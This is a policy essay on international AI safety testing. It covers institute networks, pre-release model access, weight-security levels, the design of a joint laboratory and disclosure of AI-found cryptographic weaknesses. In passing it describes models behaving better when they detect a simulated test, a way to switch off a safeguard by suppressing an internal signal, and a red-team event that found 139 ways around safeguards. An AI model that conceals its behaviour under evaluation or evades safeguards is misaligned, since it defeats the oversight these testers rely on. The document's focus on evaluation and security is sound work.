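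The American agreements allow testing in classified settings, which matters most for weapons. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can help someone design a nuclear bomb. If it gives a confident, detailed answer to a hard question, an outside scientist may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct one is secret. A weapons designer with a security clearance can tell, but can't discuss it on an ordinary computer network. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* similarly argues that only governments can run evaluations that depend on very sensitive knowledge.

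This is a strong argument for national institutes as a first step. States rarely let an international body see secrets of this kind, but their own testers can use them from the start. The disadvantage is that foreign partners may receive a conclusion, such as "the model gives no useful help", without the questions and answers they would need to check it.

### The international network

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans for a network of institutes in May 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul. The members first met in San Francisco that November, six months later. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

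Joining required little of members. Australia joined more than a year before it opened its own institute in 2026. Members did not have to contribute capital, agree on a headquarters or protect shared secrets, which explains much of why the group formed so quickly. China and India have since formed similar institutes but do not belong to the original group of ten.

For their first joint test, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta had developed and put online for anyone to download. They tested its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it made things up when it was supposed to answer from a given text.

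The main finding was that small differences in testing method could change the results. Two institutes may word a question differently, or disagree about whether a correct answer in the wrong format should count. Techniques that make a model cheaper to run could also change the results. One such technique stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory but can slightly alter the model's answers, so two institutes may be testing slightly different versions of a model they believe is the same.

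Two more joint tests followed in 2025. Singapore led the first, on safeguards in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the automated systems that graded the answers. The second covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

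The problem of method is worse with agents, because testers have to decide how many steps an agent may take, which tools it gets and how often it may try again. For example, if a model broke into a test network in 20% of its attempts, an institute that allowed one attempt would report a success rate of 20%, while an institute that allowed five independent attempts and counted any success would report 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

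Both figures are correct. But if governments had agreed to restrict any model that succeeds more than half of the time, only one institute's result would trigger the restriction. Governments that want international rules based on capability thresholds, including the signatories of the Call for Control, first need to agree on details like the number of attempts. The network is well suited to working out these details.

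In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the work the members had already been doing. The coordinator can arrange meetings and propose methods, but it can't order another member to test a model or share a result.

Britain has also built its own links. Leung visited Australian leaders in 2025 to discuss the institute's work, and Britain reached an agreement with Australia in 2026 and renewed its partnership with Canada. At the end of November Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). These offers are more useful to countries with few testers than to the United States, which mainly needs partners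 to accept its results.

### What members can share

The network has no secure laboratory, and no public rule entitles its members to secret material. What members can share depends on who controls the material.

| Material | Who must agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Openly available models and testing software | Nobody beyond the terms of the licence | Llama 3.1 405B, Inspect |
| Unreleased models | The developer and, in practice, its home government | An early version of a company's next model |
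| Faults that the developer has not fixed | Usually the developer, under a confidentiality agreement | A way to make a chatbot give weapons instructions |
| Classified tests and results | The government that classified them | Questions that reveal how a weapon works |

The network's tests on Llama and on languages used models that anyone could download, so members did not have to share confidential material with each other. Joint testing of unreleased models has worked best between two countries. In 2024 the British and American institutes both tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. The institutes then compared their results. Each had the developer's permission, so neither needed to pass a model to the other.

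Governments normally share classified material through older agreements between their intelligence services. Four of the ten members (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Kenya, Japan and the European members do not, though some have separate arrangements with Washington or London. An American official might therefore be able to discuss a dangerous result with a British colleague but not in a network meeting.

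Growing trust among the network's members helps, but it is unlikely to turn the network into a secure institution by itself. Japan, for example, would still need an agreement on classified AI findings, and a developer would still need to consent before Japanese testers saw its model.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain had some warning in June 2026, when an American directive barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's foreign employees in the United States, and Anthropic shut out American users too because it could not reliably check nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

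On 16 June, during the shutdown, a British minister reassured the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This record, though impressive, showed only what companies and the American government had previously allowed.

Anthropic launched the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and gave it only to approved partners, which did not include the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had said that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

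On 24 September Politico reported a likely explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

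It isn't clear when the White House made the request, so Anthropic may have been complying with it on 1 September or making its own decision. At about the same time, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain never lost access to every new American model.

The United States wanted to test the models first so that it could secure American systems before partners received them (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). A model that is very good at hacking can find weaknesses in software that banks, hospitals and armies use, and whoever runs it first learns of them first. Each additional government with access is another possible source of leaks, and a leak could be disastrous until engineers have repaired the software. A series of incidents in which AI systems broke into real computers made this worry more pressing.

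An American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", but the institute had routinely tested American models before release. Either American reviewers had always gone first without causing a noticeable delay, or the official was describing a new policy as an old one. Bloomberg treated the policy as a change.

The American argument is reasonable, but British hospitals use much of the same software. While American engineers repair their systems, British engineers may not know that theirs are vulnerable. The United States could prevent most of this harm by reporting weaknesses to Britain as it finds them, even if it withholds the model for a few more weeks. An agreement between institutes should therefore set a shorter deadline for sharing findings than for sharing models.

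On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said, according to The Indian Express, that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 23 October Anthropic and the institute published separate reports on the earlier testing accident, so they were evidently still cooperating.

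### The weakness in voluntary access

Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1 although it had an experienced institute, a friendly government in Washington and good relations with Anthropic. It had little to withhold in return because it has no major developer of its own (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company). Other members of the network were in a weaker position because, unlike Britain, none of them had received the original Mythos model for testing. When Britain loses access, its partners may therefore lose their best independent source of information.

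De Zoete argued in his letter that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is partly right. If OpenAI's best model can suddenly carry out a new kind of attack, Anthropic's probably can too or soon will. But safeguards differ between companies, so testing GPT-6 Astra won't reveal a fault in the safeguards on Mythos 5.1.

The public also can't easily tell when access ends. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked whether the institute had received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Companies may cooperate more readily in private, but this policy also makes it easy for a company to stop cooperating without the public knowing. A government could protect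 commercial secrets and still publish, after each major release, whether its institute had tested the model.

The agreement should guarantee partners a minimum number of days with a model before release, with a short emergency exception that expires unless the home government renews it. If it promised access "after American review", the review could use up all the time before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model 30 days before its planned release and American testers take 25. Britain would have five days left, which might be enough for a quick check but would be far too short to study how the model behaves under prolonged attack.

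The developer's home government would have to sign that agreement. Britain could also require companies by law to submit models before selling them there, which would deal with a reluctant company. The law would help much less if the White House were reluctant, since Anthropic could obey the American request and keep the model off the British market.

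## Protecting secrets with staff from several countries

A joint laboratory with staff from five countries must have security strict enough to satisfy its most suspicious member country, but still let enough people see the work to justify its funding. It has five kinds of secret to protect.

| Secret | Who might take it | What the thief gains | When it can stop being secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival states, criminal groups, dishonest employees | A copy that runs without the developer's safeguards | When equally capable models are public |
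| Training methods | Rival developers and states | Years of research for very little money | When the developer agrees, or rivals already know them |
| Dangerous test results | Criminals, terrorists, hostile states | Instructions for an attack | When the fault no longer matters |
| Company plans and customer data | Competitors, or staff who later work for one | A commercial advantage | When the contract allows it |
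| Members' intelligence | Other states, including fellow members | Knowledge of how a spy agency works | When the member that supplied it agrees |

Some safety findings lose most of their value if they stay secret. If the laboratory discovers a training method that stops models from deceiving their users, it should publish the method, because the public is protected only if developers use it. Test questions should stay secret, because a developer that trains its model on published questions can get a good score without making the model any safer.

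Model weights are easier to guard than training methods because the files are so large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only one gigabyte a day leave the room, stealing them all would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. A training method may fit into a few sentences, which an engineer can repeat to someone else. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to obtain such methods. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even attackers with few resources could get them by targeting people.

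Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of progress, or three halvings, would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) introduced its scale for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts from governments, AI developers and the security industry. Each level on the scale includes all the measures of the levels below it.

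| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, access logs, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people |
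| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, no personal devices near the computers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND offers them as a guide rather than a formal standard.

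In 2024 RAND thought reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. In September 2024 Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had reached even SL3.

No independent rating of the leading developers seems to be public as of December 2026. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already meet the two lowest levels of a parallel scale for protecting training methods.

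*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts, and concludes that no single company can handle attacks by states. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and would gain if companies followed the paper's advice. But Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, also expected companies to need intelligence agencies' help at the top levels.

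People are still working out how to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American effort, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for data centres. The leading developers are probably around SL2 or SL3, though outsiders can't check. A joint laboratory that wants SL5 would have to build much of the necessary security from scratch.

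A very secure laboratory also can't make up for an insecure developer. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5% chance of stealing a second copy from the laboratory. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95, or 14.5%. The second copy makes theft more likely, even though the laboratory is twice as safe as the developer. The founders could avoid the added risk by having the joint team use the existing copy in a guarded room at the developer's data centre.

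### Inside the guarded room

The computers that hold the weights should have no connection to the internet or to office machines. Staff use them from a guarded room and leave phones, watches and laptops outside, because someone with a camera can copy a screen without touching the network. Guards search the room regularly for hidden devices.

Nobody should be able to move the weights alone. The laboratory can encrypt them and split the key among five officials, one from each country, so that any three of them can decrypt the weights but fewer can't. Two governments then can't remove the weights by themselves, and if two refuse to cooperate, the other three can keep working.

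The laboratory should automatically log every use of the weights and keep the logs on separate hardware, so that an administrator can't erase evidence of their own theft. RAND also recommends delaying the release of data so that someone can review it first.

The experts RAND interviewed were especially keen on confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that whoever runs the machine can't read it. This would reassure members who don't entirely trust the host country. RAND considered the technology unready for large AI systems in 2024, and Gekker and colleagues still list it among the top priorities in 2026.

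Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A limit of twenty would let each of the five governments choose four people, so most of the fifty researchers in the joint team would have no access to the weights. RAND thinks better software can ease this problem, because a researcher who can measure a model but not copy it is much less dangerous.

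Protecting methods disrupts ordinary work more than protecting weights does. The highest security levels proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include shielded rooms that block electronic signals, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which Groves used in the Manhattan Project. Good AI researchers can easily find jobs elsewhere, so a laboratory that imposes all these measures on everyone may be very secure but produce mediocre research.

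### Who may work there

A multinational laboratory can't limit hiring to one country's citizens and have a single agency vet them all, as a national laboratory can. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. The American directive of June 2026 went further and shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. The founding agreement should therefore exempt staff in named jobs from nationality rules, and the developer's home government has to accept the exemption before the work starts.

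Each government usually vets its own citizens, because it holds their police and intelligence records. Another government accepts the clearance only if the two have an agreement, and it may still withhold its most sensitive material. Governments have some reason to be cautious, since General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on the British vetting that had cleared Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy.

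Vetting for the highest clearances often takes months, and founders who need a whole team cleared may wait much longer than the average for one person. If each of ten researchers has an 80% chance of receiving a clearance within six months, and the cases are independent, the chance that all ten have one by then is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. AI developers also keep releasing new models during the wait. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the American directive had blocked Mythos 5, so a researcher who applied to study one model might receive permission after its successor had replaced it.

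Founders can begin vetting staff while diplomats are still negotiating, just as CERN's founders began engineering work before their treaty took effect. Researchers waiting for clearance can work on public models. Gekker and colleagues also want governments to adapt vetting to AI. This seems sensible because someone who can only query a model poses less danger than someone who can decrypt its weights.

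Competition law can deter companies from sending staff. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of an antitrust case can stop developers from sharing safety information. He wants American authorities to state which kinds of cooperation they allow. A joint laboratory would need similar assurances from several countries. Those countries could let staff discuss test methods and accidents but forbid any talk of prices or release dates.

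### One experiment, from request to publication

The laboratory described here is hypothetical, because no public account seems to describe a multinational AI laboratory that works in tiers. Most of its technical controls come from RAND. It has an open area for public models, a restricted area where staff can query new models, and an inner room for work on the new models' weights.

Claire Roy, a Canadian interpretability researcher, works on the model that can break into hospitals and power grids. Her colleagues have noticed that it attacks a simulated hospital less often when it detects the simulation. Roy wants to find the activity inside the model that accompanies this detection, so that testers could tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

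| Step | Who approves it | What leaves the site |
|---|---|---|
| Roy submits a two-page request | The research director | Nothing |
| She tries her code on a public model | Her team leader | Anything she likes |
| She receives two weeks of access to the new model's weights | The security chief, the developer and its home government | Nothing |
| She runs the experiment in the inner room | Two key holders, one from the laboratory and one from the developer | Nothing |
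| She takes her results out of the inner room | A reviewer from the developer and one from a member state other than Canada | Graphs and summary statistics |
| The laboratory reports a dangerous fault | The laboratory's director | Details for the developer, defensive advice for hospitals and grid operators in all five countries |
| Roy publishes a paper | A publication board with one member from each country | The detection method and the results on the public model |

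The director first asks whether an older model would be enough for Roy's work. It wouldn't, because only the newest one hides its abilities this well. The home government has ten working days to object to her request, and if it doesn't, it is treated as having consented. Roy still does most of her programming in the open area, where mistakes do little harm and she can ask anyone for help.

A colleague watches Roy work in the inner room. The software lets Roy measure activity inside the model but has no command for copying weights. Her results stay in a holding file for 48 hours while the reviewers check them. The reviewers release summary statistics but withhold the raw measurements, which could help someone imitate the model.

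Roy finds the signal she was looking for, but she also finds that anyone who suppresses it can switch off one of the model's safeguards. The developer gets the details at once and has 90 days to repair the fault. It can ask the publication board for more time but can't forbid publication. The home government can remove specific passages that would help an attacker, but it has to explain each cut to the board. Roy repeats her main experiment on the public model so that outside scientists can check her method without seeing the secret model.

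Roy will still remember what she saw at the laboratory when she goes home to Canada. The laboratory can legally require her to keep it secret, but its best protection is to show her only what the experiment requires.

### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat. Post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers, don't have these weaknesses.

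*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing their progress privately with the US government since the summer. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, reportedly asked them to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it.

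The reports rely on unnamed sources, and VandeHei could not find out whether every company complied. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The best reason for a pause is that an attack can't be stolen before someone develops it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared Chinese theft, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* warns that thieves might take code-breaking methods from AI companies. A developer at SL2 or SL3 can't reliably prevent theft by a determined state.

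The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of her field, opposes slowing the research. She welcomes careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries could find the same weaknesses during a pause. Cryptographers also come to trust a system by trying to break it and failing. Goldwasser has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

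The value of a pause depends largely on how close the rivals are. If a rival will find the weakness within a year and hospitals need four years to replace their encryption, a pause leaves defenders unaware of the weakness and gains them little. If the rival is many years behind and could catch up only by stealing, a pause looks much better. Even then, the companies point out a serious drawback. They test models' cryptographic skills before release to learn what the models can do, and a developer that stopped testing might sell a code-breaking model without knowing it.

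The small team that the NSA reportedly proposed could be a reasonable compromise. It could confirm that a weakness exists and that the replacement resists it, then stop before turning the weakness into a practical attack. The stopping point is unclear, however, because engineers need to know how strong an attack is to decide how long keys should be and which systems to replace first.

### When secrecy helps and when it delays a defence

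The companies and agencies handled three sets of cryptographic findings differently in 2026.

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, July | None, because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard | The attack itself |
| Papers on lattices, November | None in practice, because the attack needs far too much computing | The full papers, two weeks after outside cryptographers saw them |
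| Private discoveries, December | No immediate and widespread threat, but enough for an official warning | Advice to upgrade faster, without the attack or the names of the affected systems |

Openness helped with HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that an AI model found. The attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and HAWK's developers withdrew the scheme from the American standards process the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. If Anthropic had kept the attack secret, engineers might have built the flawed scheme into products.

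The lattice papers were about mathematics used in some of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic showed them to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, along with an independent assessment that the attack was impractical (Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*).

Confidentiality was hard to maintain for even two weeks. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew about a paper in advance, posted a scrambled version of its title, and somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning (thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). Meanwhile, rumours had made the danger seem much greater than it was (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*).

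Keeping the attack secret probably protected the public in the case of the private discoveries, because defenders could act without knowing how it worked. The American standards body NIST had already finalised replacements in 2024. On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had found weaknesses but did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). The NSA also told operators of its most sensitive networks to remove several older encryption methods (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

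The warning quickly led the internet company Cloudflare to move its deadline for upgrading from 2029 to 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

Keeping the existence of the weaknesses secret is harder to defend. Spies already store encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a hospital needs *m* years to upgrade, its records must stay private for *s* years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in *t* years. If *m* + *s* is greater than *t*, the attacker will read some records while they still matter. With *m* = 4, *s* = 20 and *t* = 10, the hospital is already far too late to protect much of what it sends. It can't recall those records, so each month of delay exposes another month's records.

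The government could have issued its December warning months earlier without revealing the attack. It may have needed some of that time to check the discoveries, since a false alarm would have been expensive. President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption. The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was avoidable.

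At least one ally seems to have known more about the discovery than the public did. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was new and valid (HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). He is unlikely to have said so based only on press reports. It isn't public when Britain learned of the discovery, or whether other allies did.

A joint laboratory could treat the existence of a weakness and the method of exploiting it as separate secrets, each with its own deadline for disclosure. When staff confirm a weakness, the laboratory might tell every member within a week that it exists and what to use instead, while only a small team learns how to exploit it. This is harder when nothing can replace the vulnerable system, because a public warning would show attackers where to look and give defenders nothing to install. The laboratory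 should then first alert the people who can build a repair or disconnect the vulnerable systems.

### Signs that the arrangement is failing

Unexplained copying is the most obvious sign of theft. Security staff should regularly search every server and compare what they find with the list of authorised copies. They can plant decoy files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and RAND recommends that they also try to steal the weights as a test. If nobody ever raises an alarm during these exercises, the absence of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Theft of methods is harder to detect. Somebody should investigate when an outside developer suddenly adopts a technique that the laboratory never published, although the developer may have invented it independently.

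Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at an event in Virginia under a US government programme. They found 139 new ways around safeguards, but the government never published the report on their findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites people familiar with the matter, who said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive is unconfirmed.

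Company representatives attended the event, so the developers of those systems could have repaired the faults, but others lost the chance to learn from them. Officials apparently didn't have to classify the report to keep it unpublished, so a rule that covers only classification would miss such cases. The laboratory should instead require a written explanation, for every unpublished finding, of the harm that publication would cause. Each explanation should expire after a fixed period unless a reviewer from another member state renews it.

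Members should also watch whether their researchers are being excluded from work they fund. A country that pays 20% of the budget and gets 2% of the research time on new models is mostly paying for other countries' research. Some of the gap may be fair if the country has few cleared researchers. The laboratory could report to its governing board every quarter how many requests it refused, on what grounds, and how long applicants of each nationality waited.

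Even those figures would miss models whose existence is secret, because a researcher can't ask to study a model they have never heard of. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. The founding agreement could require each home government to tell the board how many secret models it is holding back, even if it doesn't name them.

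## Choosing one central site or a network

Five governments setting up a joint laboratory could put its guarded rooms and vetted staff in one building, or they could keep their researchers in their own countries and link them. Founders rarely choose between these on scientific grounds alone, because every member wants some of the jobs. Four structures cover most of the possibilities.

One laboratory:

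- The laboratory employs all the staff.
- It keeps the model weights on its own computers.
- The members pay into one budget.
- A director runs the work and answers to a board of members.

One organisation with several sites:

- The organisation employs everyone, wherever they work.
- It keeps the weights at one or more of its computing sites.
- The members pay into one budget, and a host may pay extra to attract a site.
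- One board and one director decide for all the sites.

A coordinated network:

- Each country employs its own researchers.
- Developers keep the weights or lend them to a national institute.
- Each country pays for its own institute.
- Each institute chooses its own work, and joint projects need everyone's agreement.

A network with one shared secure facility:

- National institutes employ the researchers, and the facility employs a few guards and engineers.
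- The facility holds the weights, so the institutes don't need copies.
- Each country pays for its own institute and a share of the facility.
- The institutes choose their research, but a joint board decides who may enter the facility and what may leave it.

CERN is partly a network with a shared facility, though people who want a "CERN for AI" usually imagine one large laboratory. Most of the physicists who use CERN's machines work for universities in their own countries. LIGO, which detects gravitational waves, is another example of such a network. According to *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, more than 1,000 scientists from 18 countries have analysed LIGO's data, most of which comes from two American detectors.

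### One talent hub for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues in detail for concentration. Its paper *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European institution that would try to invent trustworthy AI and also train large models. Its researchers would work in one "talent hub", and its computers would be housed on one to five campuses.

Good AI researchers are scarce, and Juijn and colleagues think these researchers learn most from each other when they work in the same place. San Francisco attracts 17% of the world's venture funding for AI, more than twice as much as the EU. Juijn and colleagues admit that people at an institution spread across several sites would have more varied opinions and try more experiments, but they expect such an institution to lose the competition for staff.

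The computers can be in a different place from the researchers. Researchers like a big city with good transport, while a data centre needs space and steady electricity. But the chips that train a model have to exchange data constantly, so putting some in every member state would waste much of their computing power. Juijn and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to five campuses.

They wanted 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips. They estimated the total cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €24.5 billion for computers, connections and buildings, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, or €500,000 per person per year.

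By comparison, the governments behind EFAI, the European laboratory announced in December 2026, are considering computing time equal to that of about 11,400 chips, under 3% of the 400,000 in the think tank's plan. One campus could easily hold 11,400 chips, so if EFAI spreads its computing over several countries, it will be for political reasons or because using existing machines is convenient.

The think tank's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), proposes a somewhat less centralised hub. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, while programme directors would pay universities and companies to pursue other ideas. A board of member countries would have final control, advised by two boards of independent experts. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join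 at a lower tier, without access to the most sensitive technology.

Security is the weak point of this plan for a secure safety laboratory. Juijn and colleagues would protect most research, with interpretability as one example, only to SL1 or SL2 on RAND's scale, which stops amateurs and some professional hackers. That is enough for research on public models. But interpretability researchers studying a new frontier model need its weights, so they would have to move to the more secure tier, away from many of the colleagues they came to work with.

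Public AI (2025) describes a related idea, an "Airbus for AI", which would be a public-private frontier laboratory for Europe and countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia. Airbus can build wings in one country and fuselages in another because the parts don't have to exchange data during construction.

### A university institute and a containment laboratory

In May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute. It would have a laboratory at an American university and perhaps satellite centres elsewhere. The US National Science Foundation would lead it, and the member governments would jointly fund and govern it under a founding agreement.

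A university already has offices, administrators and researchers from many fields, so the institute could open quickly and keep some independence from politicians. These advantages suit a body that publishes its work. But Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted AI that supports democratic values and economic growth, and an open campus is a poor place to store model weights that foreign spies want.

They also cite research on ten countries and regions which found that papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to become highly cited. This is weak evidence for a central institute, because good scientists attract foreign partners anyway and many write joint papers without leaving home.

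*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, starts with the dangers instead. It compares a shared laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". For operating rules, it looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists in sealed suits study viruses such as Ebola. Its design also covers how to prevent leaks and respond if advanced AI begins to threaten global security.

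Biosafety Level 4 laboratories are a useful comparison because they are run on the assumption that the virus they study may escape. They limit who enters, rehearse accidents and put several barriers between the virus and the outside. An AI laboratory that studies models with advanced hacking abilities needs the same precautions. However, an AI researcher can take a training method out of the laboratory just by remembering it, which isn't possible with a virus. There are also dozens of these laboratories, and most belong to one country rather than several, so they are a better precedent for how to run a dangerous laboratory than for having only one.

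### An allied project or a growing coalition

Belfield proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and Western AI companies to train frontier models. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology and contracts according to what they paid. (He notes that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.)

The partners would start with a pilot. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model, assessing risks carefully throughout. If it went well, they would buy the following generation and repeat the process every year or two. Later, chip makers would sell their best chips to the project first, which would draw companies' own frontier work into it. Agreements with rival states would come last.

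A pilot lets governments find out whether they can work together before they commit hundreds of billions of dollars. Unlike a half-built fusion reactor, the chips remain mostly useful if the partnership fails.

The clusters would be in the United States, and American agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after informing and consulting its allies, who could object or withdraw but would have no formal votes. Allies would have even less say than under MacAskill's plan, which lets them vote.

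Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties, using his own judgement rather than measurements. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding an arms race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. Adding up the ranks would be a mistake, because a project that never happens provides none of the other six benefits.

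Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants a coalition that starts small and grows to include nearly every country. He sets out four steps in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. First, the members build chips and data centres that even the most capable states can't break into. They then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for more capable models, develop those models together, and finally share the benefits around the world.

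The order matters because anything the coalition invents before it has good security will probably be stolen. The order also lets governments complete the first two steps, which provide most of what a safety laboratory needs, and then decide not to take the third.

Brundage suggests that members commit gradually, so that none has to take a large risk alone. For example, one company gives 1% of its computing power, a second matches it, the first raises its share to 3%, and so on. Members could also sign promises that bind them only once enough others have signed.

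He leaves open whether the project would be in one place. One of his ideas is a data centre where several companies share guards and electricity but keep separate chips. National institutes could share a secure facility in much the same way.

### Speed, expertise and duplicated work

A network usually starts sooner than a central laboratory, as the network of AI safety institutes did, because some of its members already have staff and budgets. A central laboratory needs an agreement, a building and researchers who are willing to move.

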